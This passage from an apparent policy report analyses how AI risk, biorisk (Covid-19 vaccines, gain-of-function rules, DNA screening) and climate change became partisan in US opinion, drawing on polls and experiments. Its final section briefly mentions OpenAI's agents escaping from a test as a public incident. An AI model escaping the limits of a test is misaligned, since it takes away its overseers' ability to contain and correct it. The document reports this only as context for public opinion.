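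The November 2026 statement had a narrower target. The Next Web reported that CAIS organised it, that it called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and that its signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want faster AI development. CAIS had received millions from Open Philanthropy, whose main donor had invested in Anthropic. A tightly coordinated network would be unlikely to attack one of its most valuable companies just before the company's stock market listing. Still, Sacks's supporters could answer that a public quarrel does the donors little harm.

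### The 2026 campaigns

Semafor's *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* reports that before the November midterms, both Democrats and Republicans had started to win votes in local races by opposing AI or promising to limit its growth. It quotes Michael Toscano, whose survey appeared earlier, blaming the unpopularity of Trump's policy on an adviser from "Big Tech". He meant Sacks, who had used the same tactic against effective altruists.

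Democrats then won both houses of Congress by wide margins. The law firm WilmerHale noted that candidates of both parties had campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. According to a post-election analysis in Transformer, AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but groups campaigning for AI safety did well and the industry's groups did poorly.

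A group's record of wins and losses can't show whether its endorsements helped. Suppose a safety group backs ten candidates and eight win. Its support gained two seats if six of the ten would have won without it, but lost one if nine would have. Groups also tend to choose candidates who are already likely to win, and in a year when Democrats won widely, any group that backed mostly Democrats would look successful.

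Canvassers' reports are skewed because the people who open the door and stay to talk are not typical voters. Canvassers also adjust their words to each listener, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the messenger from the effect of the frame. A campaign could isolate the messenger's effect by using one script and randomly choosing which streets hear it from a local pastor and which from a safety group's volunteer. Someone else would then need to survey the residents a few weeks later, including those who never opened the door.

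## Pandemics and biorisk after Covid-19

Biorisk became political because the whole public lived through a pandemic and argued about it, whereas attacks on effective altruism mostly reached politicians, donors and journalists.

Before Covid-19, Americans thought engineered biology and AI were about equally likely to cause harm. GovAI, an AI policy research centre, published a survey in 2019 in which 2,000 Americans each rated some of 15 global risks. On average, respondents put the likelihood of harm at 45% for both AI and synthetic biology, the design and construction of new organisms or biological parts. These were the lowest estimates for any of the 15 risks. The average was 50% for the spread of infectious diseases and 69% for natural disasters, and respondents expected infectious diseases to do more damage than synthetic biology. The ratings are for the public as a whole, so they don't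 show whether Democrats and Republicans already differed.

### How agreement on Covid-19 broke down

Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on restrictions at the start of the pandemic. *Endorsements vs. information* (Baxter-King, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) cites surveys from March 2020 in which 89% of Democrats and 84% of Republicans approved of cancelling large gatherings, and similar shares approved of restricting travel. By the autumn, only about half of Republicans supported travel restrictions, while Democratic support remained higher.

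Democrats and Republicans differed in their attitudes to a Covid-19 vaccine months before one existed. *COVID-19 and vaccine hesitancy* tracked Americans' attitudes from March to August 2020 on a scale from 1 to 7. In March, Democrats averaged 5.39 and Republicans 4.57. The Republican average then slipped, while the Democratic one stayed level. Republicans were also less favourable to vaccines in general (5.17 against 5.83), so part of the gap probably predated the pandemic.

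Between May and October 2020, Democrats and Republicans moved further apart on masks but closer together on whether they intended to get vaccinated, according to *Partisanship, Messaging, And The COVID-19 Vaccine*. Trump was promising a vaccine before the November election, which probably made the idea less attractive to Democrats. After Joe Biden became president, a Democratic administration ran the vaccination campaign. By October 2021, 91% of Democrats but only 62% of Republicans had received a vaccine, according to figures cited in *Counter-stereotypical messaging and partisan cues* (Larsen, Ryan and colleagues, 2023). *Partisan differences in healthcare decision-making* notes that party now predicts Covid-19 vaccination better than education, race or health insurance does.

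### Could Republicans sell the vaccine to Republicans?

If party leaders helped create this divide, they might also be able to narrow it. In *Elite party cues increase vaccination intentions among Republicans*, Pink and colleagues (2021) randomly showed unvaccinated Republicans a vaccine endorsement by Republican politicians, one by Democratic politicians or a neutral text. Intentions to get vaccinated were 5.7% higher after the Republican endorsement than after the neutral text, and 7.0% higher than after the Democratic one. The Democratic endorsement therefore lowered intentions by only a little over 1% relative to the neutral text.

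Backlash was clearer when Republicans were asked whether they would encourage other people to get the vaccine. Those who saw Democrats endorse it said they were less likely to do so. Someone may be willing to get vaccinated and still not want to be seen promoting the other party's cause. Pink and colleagues also found that the Republican endorsement seemed to work by changing what people thought Republican politicians wanted them to do, though the researchers couldn't randomise that belief.

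A small experiment with Trump himself gave a similar result. Robertson, Bentele and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of political versus expert messaging on vaccination intentions of Trump voters*, assigned 387 unvaccinated Trump voters to a video of Trump endorsing the vaccine, a video of an expert giving facts about it, or a control group. People who saw Trump were 85% more likely than the control group to answer "yes" rather than "no" when asked if they intended to get vaccinated. With roughly 130 people in each group, the true effect could be far smaller. Trump also made political claims, so the two videos differed in content as well as speaker.

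Both experiments excluded Democrats, but a national endorsement reaches them too. In October 2020, Baxter-King and colleagues asked 14,946 Americans whether they would take a free, safe and effective vaccine, and randomly varied who had endorsed it. About two-thirds of the control group said they would. Trump's endorsement lowered that share by 9.2 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 5 points. It raised intentions to vaccinate among strong Republicans but lowered them by more among Democrats.

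Timing also matters. When Baxter-King and colleagues repeated the experiment in spring 2021 with 7,249 people who were still unvaccinated, none of the endorsements clearly helped. Biden's endorsement lowered intentions to get vaccinated by 9.7 points and Barack Obama's lowered them by 10.9, including among Democrats. The researchers hadn't expected this. They suggest that Democrats who had avoided the vaccine may have had weak ties to their party, or may have taken any famous person's endorsement as a sign that something was wrong with the vaccine. They didn't preregister their analyses, so surprising results like this one need to be replicated.

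The spring result is hard to reconcile with Pink's and Robertson's results. This may be because Baxter-King and colleagues added only a short statement that Trump had endorsed the vaccine, whereas Robertson's participants watched him endorse it. People who have already heard a leader's position learn little from a line of text, but a video may still remind them of it.

Factual messages affected the two parties more evenly. In 2022, a warning about a winter surge, with information about boosters, raised intentions to get one by more than 8 points, with similar increases across parties. In June 2021, telling people that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) recommended a particular mask rule raised support for it by 6 points among both Democrats and Republicans. The CDC was then part of Biden's government, so an institution's name doesn't necessarily provoke the reaction that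 a president's name does. Some of the other factual messages had little effect on anyone.

### An advertisement in a thousand counties

Larsen and colleagues measured vaccinations rather than intentions. In October 2021, they ran a 27-second YouTube advertisement made from Fox News interviews in which Trump recommended the vaccine. From Trump-leaning counties with low vaccination rates, they randomly selected 1,014 to receive the advertisement and compared them with counties that didn't. The campaign cost just under $100,000 and reached 6 million people.

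The advertisement produced an estimated 103 extra vaccinations in the average county, or about 104,000 in total, at roughly a dollar each. The standard error was 79, so a two-sided 95% confidence interval runs from about 52 fewer vaccinations per county to 257 more. Larsen and colleagues used a one-tailed test, arguing that the campaign could not lower vaccinations because most people who were still unvaccinated were Republicans. Even so, the P value was 0.097, above the usual 5% threshold. When they measured vaccination rates instead of counts and gave larger counties more weight, the result was not significant at the 10% level either.

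The central estimate also looks high. It implies that one viewer in 58 got vaccinated because of the advertisement. Yet many viewers must already have had the vaccine, and in the average county only 12% watched to the end. Larsen and colleagues note that advertisements usually have tiny effects on behaviour. Still, the campaign was so cheap that a much smaller effect would have justified its cost.

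The experiment tests Trump's advertisement as a whole and can't isolate the effect of his name, because no county saw the same message from a doctor or an unknown actor. The response was stronger in counties where Trump had less than 69.4% support than in his strongest counties. If loyalty to Trump were all that mattered, one would expect the reverse. Perhaps the people who remained unvaccinated in his strongest counties had firmer objections.

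### Anthony Fauci

Anthony Fauci, who directed the government's institute for infectious diseases, became the best-known scientist of the pandemic. In the October 2020 experiment, his endorsement raised intentions to get vaccinated by 5.5 points, with no sign that the effect differed by party. When people read that both he and Trump had endorsed the vaccine, the negative effect of Trump's endorsement disappeared.

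Trump attacked Fauci strongly after losing the election. By the following spring, Fauci's endorsement of a vaccine had no clear effect, although that experiment included only unvaccinated people. Faulkner (2021), in *46% of US Voters Believe Fauci Lied Over Gain-of-Function Virus Research*, reports a June 2021 Rasmussen poll on whether he had told the truth about government funding for risky virus experiments. In that poll, 63% of Democrats thought he had, compared with 22% of Republicans, and 66% of Republicans thought he had lied. The poll was about a funding dispute rather than a vaccine endorsement, so the 41-point gap doesn't measure how far opinion moved in eight months. But Fauci, who had recently persuaded people in both parties, was by then a partisan figure.

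Opinion of Fauci has hardly changed since. In a May survey of 1,060 likely voters (Rasmussen Reports, *Toplines*, 2026), 36% said he had told the truth and 43% said he hadn't, compared with 40% and 46% five years earlier. Only 38% called themselves very or somewhat familiar with the research in question, yet 79% gave a verdict on his honesty about it, so at least 41% judged what he said about a subject they didn't know well. The pollster gave them a one-sentence definition of the research, but many were probably answering based on their general opinion of Fauci.

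Other scientists lost trust as well. According to Harvard's Shorenstein Center, the share of Americans with high trust in scientists fell from 58% in 2020 to 36% in 2025, with a steeper drop among Republicans. This complicates the advice to let experts speak about biorisk. An expert with an audience in both parties may lose half of it after one public fight with a politician.

### The laboratory-leak hypothesis

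Scientists still disagree about whether the virus came from infected animals or from a laboratory in Wuhan, the Chinese city where the first known outbreak occurred. Most Americans in both parties lean towards the laboratory, though the majority is much larger among Republicans. America's New Majority Project's *Two-Thirds of Americans Believe COVID-19 Originated in a Chinese Laboratory* cites a YouGov poll in which 85% of Republicans and 53% of Democrats thought a laboratory origin was definitely or probably true.

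A survey question can mention Wuhan without dividing the parties. According to Townhall, 75% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted Congress to question scientists who had worked with the Wuhan laboratory. The survey was for the White Coat Waste Project, which campaigns against government-funded animal experiments. The question included the claim that "many experts believe" the laboratory may have caused the pandemic, which pushed everyone towards the same answer. It was also only about seeking testimony, and few people object to finding out more.

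### How a biosafety rule changed parties

Gain-of-function research gives a pathogen new abilities, such as spreading more easily or causing worse disease. Scientists use altered pathogens to predict how a virus might evolve and to develop vaccines. Critics fear that an altered virus could escape and start the pandemic that the research was supposed to prevent. The term also covers much harmless work, so rules usually target a dangerous subset. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025) defines this subset as work that could have "significant societal consequences" and that pursues any of seven outcomes, such as helping a pathogen resist vaccines, infect new species or evade detection.

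Some biosecurity specialists were concerned about these experiments before Republicans were. After two research teams made a deadly bird flu transmissible between ferrets in 2011, these specialists spent the next few years asking governments to restrict such work. The Obama administration paused funding for several kinds of these experiments in 2014, and the first Trump administration lifted the pause in 2017. The Biden administration then wrote a stricter oversight policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*.

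On 5 May 2025, Trump signed an executive order that told officials to revise or replace the 2024 federal policy on risky pathogen research. In it, he accused the Biden administration of "recklessness" and of allowing dangerous research with too little oversight. The order stopped federal money for dangerous gain-of-function work in China and other countries with weak supervision, and suspended funding for it at home until a new policy was ready. Institutions that broke the rules could lose federal life sciences grants for up to five years.

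The people around the order gave it a strong political identity. Jay Bhattacharya, head of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), said at the signing that gain-of-function research "does not protect us from pandemics", as Reason (2025) reported. Fierce Biotech's headline *Trump's new executive order targets gain-of-function research, citing unsupported 'lab leak' theory* identified the policy as Trump's and presented its justification as doubtful, so a Democrat unfamiliar with the research could tell from the headline alone which side to take.

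Reason, a libertarian magazine, complained in September 2025 that the government had missed its own deadlines and still seemed to be funding risky work. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, called it the first explicit ban on federal support for dangerous gain-of-function research. Some specialists objected on practical grounds. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes the concern that the ban could leave the country less prepared, and Healthcare Purchasing News' *New Policy Ends Federally Supported Gain-of-Function Research* reports a similar warning from the American Society for Microbiology. Fear of pandemics can therefore lead people to either support or oppose the policy.

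### The danger or the people?

Two days after Trump signed the order, YouGov began asking Americans, without naming anyone, about "restricting gain of function research on pathogens and toxins that could increase their harmfulness". In YouGov's *Policy Support* (2025), Democrats opposed the restriction by 59% to 20%, while Republicans supported it by 49% to 34%. Support was 17% among people who voted for Kamala Harris in 2024 and 59% among those who voted for Trump.

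This reverses the usual partisan pattern on regulation. In the AI polls described earlier, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to want more rules, by 13 points or more. If people had responded only to the danger and their general views on regulation, Democrats should have supported restricting experiments that make pathogens more harmful at least as much as Republicans did.

Perhaps Republicans were keener because more of them blamed a laboratory for Covid-19. That is a reason about the danger itself, and the two YouGov polls allow a rough test of it. Suppose that belief in a leak was all that mattered, so that believers in both parties supported restrictions at the same rate *p*, and everyone else did so at the rate *q*:

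Democrats: 0.53*p* + 0.47*q* = 0.20

Republicans: 0.85*p* + 0.15*q* = 0.49

These equations have no valid solution, because *q* would have to be negative. Belief would explain the most if only believers supported restrictions. In that case, 38% of believers would have to support them to produce the Democratic figure, and the same rate would produce 32% support among Republicans. The actual Republican figure was 49%, which leaves at least 17 points of the 29-point gap between the parties unexplained. However, the polls had different samples, and Republicans may have been surer of the leak, which would give them a stronger reason to restrict research.

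Trump's association with the policy could account for the remainder. The question didn't mention him, but YouGov listed the policy with other proposals from his administration, including reopening the Alcatraz prison and a 100% tariff on foreign films. The gap on gain-of-function research was almost the same as those on a presidential commission on religious liberty (30 points) and on giving Voice of America's airtime to a conservative network (28 points). Most Democrats (67%) did support more money for apprenticeships, which was also on the list. But apprenticeships are familiar and popular, while respondents who didn't know what "gain of function" meant had little to go on except the surrounding items.

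Another possible explanation is attitudes to science rather than to any politician. The same list included cuts to the National Science Foundation and the closure of a committee on hospital infections. Next to those items, "restricting research" may have sounded like another attack on scientists, whom Democrats trust more than Republicans do.

The evidence suggests that the people and institutions associated with the policy shape opinion of it more than the danger it addresses, but only an experiment could settle the matter. Obama paused funding for this research, Biden tightened the rules and Trump banned support for the most dangerous kinds, so researchers could easily avoid deception by truthfully attaching any of the three names to a restriction, much as Barber and Pope did with Trump's contradictory positions. They could also tell half of each group that the research may have caused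 Covid-19 and the other half that it could cause a future outbreak.

### Questions that name no one

Few polls cover engineered pandemics without mentioning Covid-19 or the famous names associated with it, and the closest ones cover broader topics. Research!America (2025), which campaigns for medical research, found that almost everyone in both parties wanted the federal government to fund research on infectious diseases. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) gives the details of the "guardrails" question that produced a gap of only 5 points. Voters chose between no regulation and compulsory standards, and the description of the standards mentioned preventing the use of AI to make bioweapons. The table compares these two results with those from questions about the politics of Covid-19, including a question on vaccine deaths in Rasmussen Reports' *63% Suspect COVID-19 Cover-Up*.

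| What respondents endorsed | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal funding for infectious disease research | Research!America, January 2025 | 96% | 93% | 3 |
| AI standards, including against bioweapons | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82% | 77% | 5 |
| Congress should question scientists who worked with the Wuhan laboratory | Townhall | 75% | 75% | 0 |
| Covid-19 vaccines probably caused many unexplained deaths | Rasmussen Reports, May 2026 | 48% | 74% | 26 |
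| Restricting gain-of-function research | YouGov, May 2025 | 20% | 49% | 29 |
| Covid-19 came from a Chinese laboratory | YouGov, in America's New Majority Project | 53% | 85% | 32 |
| Fauci told the truth about funding | Rasmussen, in Faulkner | 63% | 22% | 41 |

The gap is widest on the question that names a person and narrow on the questions that don't mention Covid-19 or gain-of-function research. These differences can't be attributed to wording alone, because the questions also asked about different things. Respondents could support paying for medical research at no cost to themselves, and the AI standards covered loss of human control as well as bioweapons. Advocacy groups sponsored the polls on medical research and AI standards.

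There is even less evidence on AI-assisted biological weapons alone. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) found that 63% of adults thought AI could be used dangerously in the next few years and 17% thought it couldn't. But the question also gave chemical weapons, nuclear weapons and the blackmailing of users as examples, so a respondent could say yes because of blackmail. Security language may bring in Republicans, who were 9 points more likely than Democrats to support national-security testing of AI in the AI Policy Institute's survey. In the earlier label tests, adding man-made illnesses to the description of pandemic preparedness didn't make people like it less.

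No poll appears to have asked about DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that sell made-to-order DNA check their customers and the sequences they order. Politicians and specialists have so far treated it very differently from gain-of-function research. In *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, an article for the conservative American Enterprise Institute, Franz (2026) writes that screening has "genuine bipartisan momentum". The Republican senator Tom Cotton and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar have sponsored a bill that would make it compulsory (WinBuzzer, *AI Leaders From Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft Back DNA Screening*, 2026).

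The bill has prominent supporters outside Congress too. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined Nobel laureates and national security experts from both parties in an open letter calling for compulsory screening. Leaders of American synthetic DNA manufacturers also signed, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The letter, reprinted in GEN's *Open Letter in Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, acknowledges that the evidence on how much AI adds to the threat today is "genuinely mixed".

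Trump's May 2025 order restricting gain-of-function research also told officials to strengthen DNA screening, and Democrats still work with Republicans on screening. A president's support is evidently not enough to make a biosafety rule partisan among politicians. Screening has no link to the origin of Covid-19, there is no figure like Fauci to blame for it, and the companies it would regulate have asked for it. It has also had much less publicity, so the public may not have received a political cue about it yet.

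Nextgov's *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that the July 2026 policy sets up a group of officials to monitor the overlap between AI and biology but does not ban the use of AI in hazardous projects. If AI-designed pathogens become a public issue, people could see them as either an AI problem or a gain-of-function problem. Democrats tend to want stricter rules on AI, while Republicans tend to want them on gain-of-function research.

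Pollsters also seem not to have asked about mirror life, hypothetical bacteria built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary organisms. Some scientists have warned against creating them because immune systems might fail to recognise them. Few people outside biology have heard of the idea, so a poll taken now could record opinion before any politician takes a side, whereas YouGov asked about gain-of-function research two days after one had.

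## How climate change became a partisan cause in the United States

Pollsters started asking about climate change before the parties had fully divided over it, so their polls are the longest record of a new danger becoming partisan. A Republican president, George H. W. Bush, signed the United Nations climate treaty in 1992. The later figures in the table come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* and from the Pew surveys in *Americans Are Increasingly Pessimistic About Avoiding the Worst Effects of Climate Change* (Kennedy and Pula, 2026).

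| Say warming is due mainly to human activity | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, 2001 | 72% | 52% | 20 |
| Pew, 2016 | 66% | 20% | 46 |
| Pew, 2019 | 77% | 23% | 54 |
| Pew, 2023 | 73% | 19% | 54 |
| Gallup, March 2026 | 90% | 28% | 62 |
| Pew, March 2026 | 75% | 21% | 54 |

The rows don't form a single trend because Gallup and Pew offer different answer choices. Gallup asks people to choose between human pollution and natural changes. Pew also accepts "no solid evidence" and "not sure", which 42% of Republicans chose in 2026. In Gallup's figures, the partisan gap tripled as the share choosing human pollution fell by 24 points among Republicans and rose by 18 among Democrats. In Pew's figures, the Republican share has stayed between 19% and 24% since 2016, so most of the Republican shift probably came earlier.

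The parties have also diverged in how much they worry about climate change. In March 2026, only 6% of Republicans told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming, a record low. In a Pew survey the following month, 63% of Democrats and 14% of Republicans called climate change a very big problem. Even so, many Republicans support some action on it. Kennedy and Pula found that 54% of Republicans wanted the United States to take part in international climate efforts, and that 48% of those under 30 thought the government was doing too little, compared with 21% of those aged 50 and over.

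### Did Al Gore do it?

Many people blame the partisan divide over climate change on Al Gore, the Democratic vice president from 1993 to 2001 and presenter of the 2006 documentary *An Inconvenient Truth*. Some politicians agree. *Psychological Barriers to Bipartisan Public Support for Climate Policy* (Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman, 2018) quotes Robert Inglis, a former Republican congressman who dismissed climate change in the 1990s without looking into the science: "All I knew was that Al Gore was for it". Tim Wirth, a former Democratic senator, said that interest in climate change had come to mean support for Gore. Another Democrat, David Skaggs, blamed Newt Gingrich, who became Speaker of the House after the Republicans' 1994 victory. Skaggs said there had been many environmental Republicans to talk to before then.

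Gore's prominence doesn't fit the timing of the partisan split well. Inglis opposed climate action because of Gore in the 1990s, but 52% of Republican voters still accepted the human cause in 2001, after Gore had spent eight years as vice president and run for president. Gore may have put off politicians long before he put off their voters, which would be consistent with Zaller's theory, since politicians follow politics most closely. The timing of his film and Nobel Prize better fits the later shift among voters. But *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics* (Li, Hilgard and colleagues, 2016) lists the prize as only one of three possible causes, alongside the elections of George W. Bush and Barack Obama. Acceptance among all Americans reached its lowest point in Gallup's records in 2010, three years after the prize and one year after Congress fought over a major climate bill.

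A Gore effect is different from a general party effect, and an experiment could separate them. Let *A* be Republicans' average belief after reading an anonymous climate warning, *D* their belief when an unnamed Democratic politician gives the same warning, and *G* their belief when Gore gives it:

*G* − *A* = (*D* − *A*) + (*G* − *D*)

The party effect is the drop in belief when the warning comes from a Democrat instead of an anonymous source, and Gore's own effect is any further drop when that Democrat is Gore. If belief were 40% for the anonymous warning, 32% for the Democrat and 31% for Gore, the party label would account for eight of the nine points lost. An experiment today would probably understate both effects, because most Republicans already know where Gore and his party stand. Historical records could provide evidence of Gore's own effect if they showed that Republican doubt rose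 more after news about him than after similar news about other Democrats.

### Party cues and rival explanations

In *Party Cues in the News*, Merkley and Stecula (2020) tested whether cues from party leaders affect public scepticism about climate change. They combined nearly 200 polls into a measure of scepticism, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and used software to track possible causes in news coverage. Cues from party leaders, especially Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. To strengthen the case that the cues caused the scepticism, they also ran an experiment with party cues on 3,000 Americans.

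The results are evidence of a backlash against Democrats as a group, but they don't show how much of it was a reaction to Gore. It is also hard to use news coverage to separate the effect of who spoke from the effect of what they proposed, because Democrats are likely to appear in climate news most often when they are promoting a bill, which is also when voters hear what it would cost.

Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared doubts about climate change with doubts about evolution. Conservatives who took in more news were more sceptical about climate change but no more sceptical about evolution. A general distrust of science would not easily explain this difference. Tesler also found that opinion on climate change varied with political rhetoric over time, between countries and in an experiment. These findings are good evidence that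 political leaders shape opinion on climate change. But conservatives who follow the news hear from both Republican sceptics and Democratic campaigners, so the comparison with evolution can't show which group mattered more.

A rival explanation is that fossil fuel companies and their allies deliberately created doubt about climate change. Van Boven and colleagues cite research showing that ExxonMobil acknowledged climate change internally while buying newspaper advertorials that questioned it. In the Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, Merkley and Stecula reply that there is little evidence such campaigns "directly reached or influenced the public in a meaningful way". In an essay for the Breakthrough Institute, they add that Republicans mostly heard about the danger of climate change from politicians they opposed.

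Industry campaigns could still have influenced voters indirectly, by persuading Republican politicians and commentators to doubt climate change, which voters then took as a cue from their own side. Li and colleagues found that using conservative news media predicted low concern about climate change almost as strongly as conservative politics did, though sceptics may also seek out those media.

The cost of climate policies may matter too, since people who dislike a remedy have a motive to doubt the problem. Inglis called the 2009 bill "a big tax increase". Cost alone does not easily explain why most Republicans accepted in 2001 that humans were causing climate change, since the 1997 Kyoto Protocol had already made it clear that governments would try to limit fossil fuels. It fits better with the low point of 2010, when people still remembered a specific bill and the country was recovering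 from a recession.

The last rival explanation is sorting, in which people keep their views on climate change and switch parties. Sorting widens the partisan gap without changing the national total. A simple average of Gallup's figures for Democrats, independents and Republicans is 61% in both 2001 and 2026, as expected from sorting. However, the national figure fell to 50% in 2010 and then rose to 68% in 2017. Sorting can't produce that rise, so many people must have changed their minds in those years. Sorting may still have contributed to the gap over the whole period.

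### The same policy under two labels

Experiments can show how party labels affect support for a climate policy today, though they can't settle what happened in the 2000s. In 2014, Van Boven and colleagues showed each of 1,056 Americans one of two proposals. The first was cap-and-trade, a policy associated with Democrats that limits total emissions and lets companies trade permits. The second was a carbon tax offset by equal cuts to other taxes, an idea popular with some conservative thinkers. Half the participants read that Democrats in Congress proposed the policy and Republicans opposed it, and the other half read the reverse. The table combines both policies and shows average support on a scale from −3 to 3.

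| Who proposed the policy | Democrats' support | Republicans' support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats in Congress | 1.45 | −0.07 | 1.52 |
| Republicans in Congress | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

The gap nearly disappeared when Republicans were the sponsors. The label had about the same effect on both policies, and Republicans showed no special preference for the tax designed to suit conservatives. The labels also affected whether people said they would email their representative in support of a policy. Among Republicans, 30% said they would do so for a Republican policy and 22% for a Democratic one. Among Democrats, 43% said they would for a Democratic policy and 30% for a Republican one.

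Every version had a party label, so the experiment can't separate attraction to one's own party from backlash against the other. Republicans were almost exactly neutral about policies with a Democratic label, which looks more like indifference than hostility. Participants thought Republicans were much more opposed, estimating their average support at −0.82. Van Boven and colleagues suggest that people follow their party partly because they overestimate how partisan everyone else is, but the researchers didn't vary these beliefs at random, so people may also have inferred others' views from their own. The researchers measured support immediately, so it is not known how long the effect lasted.

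Van Boven and colleagues also found that 63% of Republicans believed in climate change in 2016, while Pew found that year that 20% believed humans were causing it. The results differ mostly because the surveys measured belief differently. Van Boven and colleagues counted anyone whose average agreement with four statements was above neutral, so a person who firmly agreed that the climate was changing could count as a believer while doubting that humans were mostly responsible.

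### The Pope's encyclical

On 18 June 2015, Pope Francis, a messenger from outside American party politics, published *Laudato Si'*, an encyclical (an official letter of church teaching) that called action on climate change a moral duty. Li and colleagues surveyed 1,381 Americans in the week before its release and 1,374 in the two weeks after. People who had heard of the encyclical were no more concerned about climate change on average than people who hadn't. Liberals who had heard of it were more concerned than other liberals, while conservatives who had heard of it were less concerned than other conservatives. Conservative Catholics who knew of it also gave the Pope less credibility on climate change.

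The Annenberg Public Policy Center, which ran the surveys, quotes Li as saying that the encyclical "backfired" with conservatives, but the evidence for that is weak. The differences were small, and people with strong views on climate change may have been more likely to notice the encyclical. To check this, Li and colleagues interviewed 602 people before and after its release. The 175 who first heard of it between the interviews didn't become significantly more polarised, though a modest effect could go undetected in a group that small.

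In *Factual or Moral Persuasion in the United States*, Schonfeld and Winter-Levy (2020) also used interviews with the same people before and after the encyclical, and found that it persuaded some Catholics by changing both their factual beliefs and their moral views. The Catholic magazine *America* (2020) reports that the shift was significant among churchgoing Catholics. This is compatible with Li's results, because few people received the message from their own priest. In a July 2015 survey cited by Li and colleagues, 40% of American Catholics had heard of the encyclical, and 23% of those had heard about it at Mass, or about 9% of American Catholics. In a survey described by *The Catholic Herald* (2026), a third had heard of it.

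The encyclical's effect doesn't seem to have lasted among Catholics as a whole. Soon after its release, YouGov found a shift in opinion. A shift about as large had followed a report on rising temperatures by two government science agencies that January, but it quickly faded. By 2023, 44% of Catholics and 46% of the general public attributed warming mostly to human activity, according to The Evangelist. Catholics had also been close to the general public before the encyclical. A lasting change among regular churchgoers could be too small to show in these totals.

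### Advertisements with conservative messengers

In a field experiment published in 2021, Matthew Goldberg and colleagues tested messengers whom Republicans might trust. According to The Journalist's Resource, they randomly assigned postcodes in two competitive congressional districts, in Missouri and Georgia, to receive online videos for a month in summer 2019. The speakers were a retired Air Force general, an evangelical academic, the Republican head of a think tank and Inglis. The general, for example, presented rising seas as a threat to military bases. People in the chosen postcodes received about seven videos on average. The researchers then surveyed 800 people who had received the videos and 800 who hadn't. Of those 1,600 people, 540 were Republicans.

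| Republicans who said that global warming | No videos | Videos | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is real | 33% | 40% | +7 |
| Has a human cause | 19% | 29% | +10 |
| Will harm future generations | 25% | 41% | +16 |

If the Republicans were split evenly between the two groups, each difference has a margin of error of 7 or 8 points, and assigning whole postcodes rather than individuals may widen it. The first difference could therefore be chance, but the last is unlikely to be. The share of Democrats who said warming is real also rose, from 87% to 93%, so the videos didn't gain support in one party by losing it in the other. Grist reports that the campaign aimed its advertisements at conservatives with middling views on climate change, so committed sceptics might react less.

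The experiment didn't include videos of a Democrat or an unknown speaker saying the same words, so it can't separate the effect of the conservative speakers from the effect of the conservative reasons they gave. The researchers also didn't measure how long the videos' effect lasted.

*Machine learning reveals how personalized climate communication can both succeed and backfire* (Harinen, Filipowicz and colleagues, 2021) reanalysed the data and reported that the videos backfired among white, middle-aged people. In the tenth of participants with the worst predicted reaction, belief in climate change was 45 points lower among those who received the videos. That figure is hard to trust because Harinen and colleagues drew people at random, with repeats allowed, before splitting each dataset into training and test sets. More than half of the people in a typical test set would therefore also be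 in the training set, which makes the model's predictions look better than they are. Their simpler analysis found a fall of less than 1 point among white participants. It also found falls of about 6 points among people aged 45 to 54 and 8 points among those aged 55 to 64, but both estimates had margins of error of 10 points or more.

### How far AI risk resembles climate change

In mid-2026, Annenberg's survey found a 22-point partisan gap on AI regulation, close to the 20-point gap on climate change that Gallup found in 2001. In both cases, the danger lay mostly in the future, the warnings came from experts, and the likely remedy was to regulate a powerful industry, and Republicans tend to dislike regulation. Most Republicans accepted in 2001 that humans were causing warming, but the partisan gap on climate change still tripled. Majority support for AI rules among Republicans therefore doesn't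 guarantee that the issue will stay bipartisan.

Opinion on AI is dividing faster than opinion on climate change did. In YouGov's polls, worry about AI ending humanity went from slightly higher among conservatives in 2023 to 17 points higher among liberals in 2026, a swing of 20 points in little more than three years. The climate gap in Gallup's polls took 25 years to grow by 42 points. But the AI gap opened because liberals became more worried while conservatives have barely changed so far, whereas on climate change Republicans moved away from their earlier view.

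AI also produces incidents that people can trace to a particular system and company, whereas the effects of climate change are harder to recognise in daily life. In 2026, Gallup found that 37% of Americans thought their winter had been colder than usual and 33% thought it had been warmer. Those who noticed warmth were more likely to blame climate change than those who noticed cold. The escape of OpenAI's agents from a test was less open to such disagreement, and an account of a similar incident persuaded conservatives in Engagious's focus groups. But visible events can still become partisan, as Covid-19 did when the parties came to disagree about masks, vaccines and the origin of the virus.

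The AI industry also differs in its public position. ExxonMobil cast doubt on a danger that its own scientists recognised, while the heads of several AI companies have warned about the dangers of their own technology. Their warnings make it harder to claim that only the industry's enemies believe in the danger, but opponents such as Sacks can call the warnings a business strategy.

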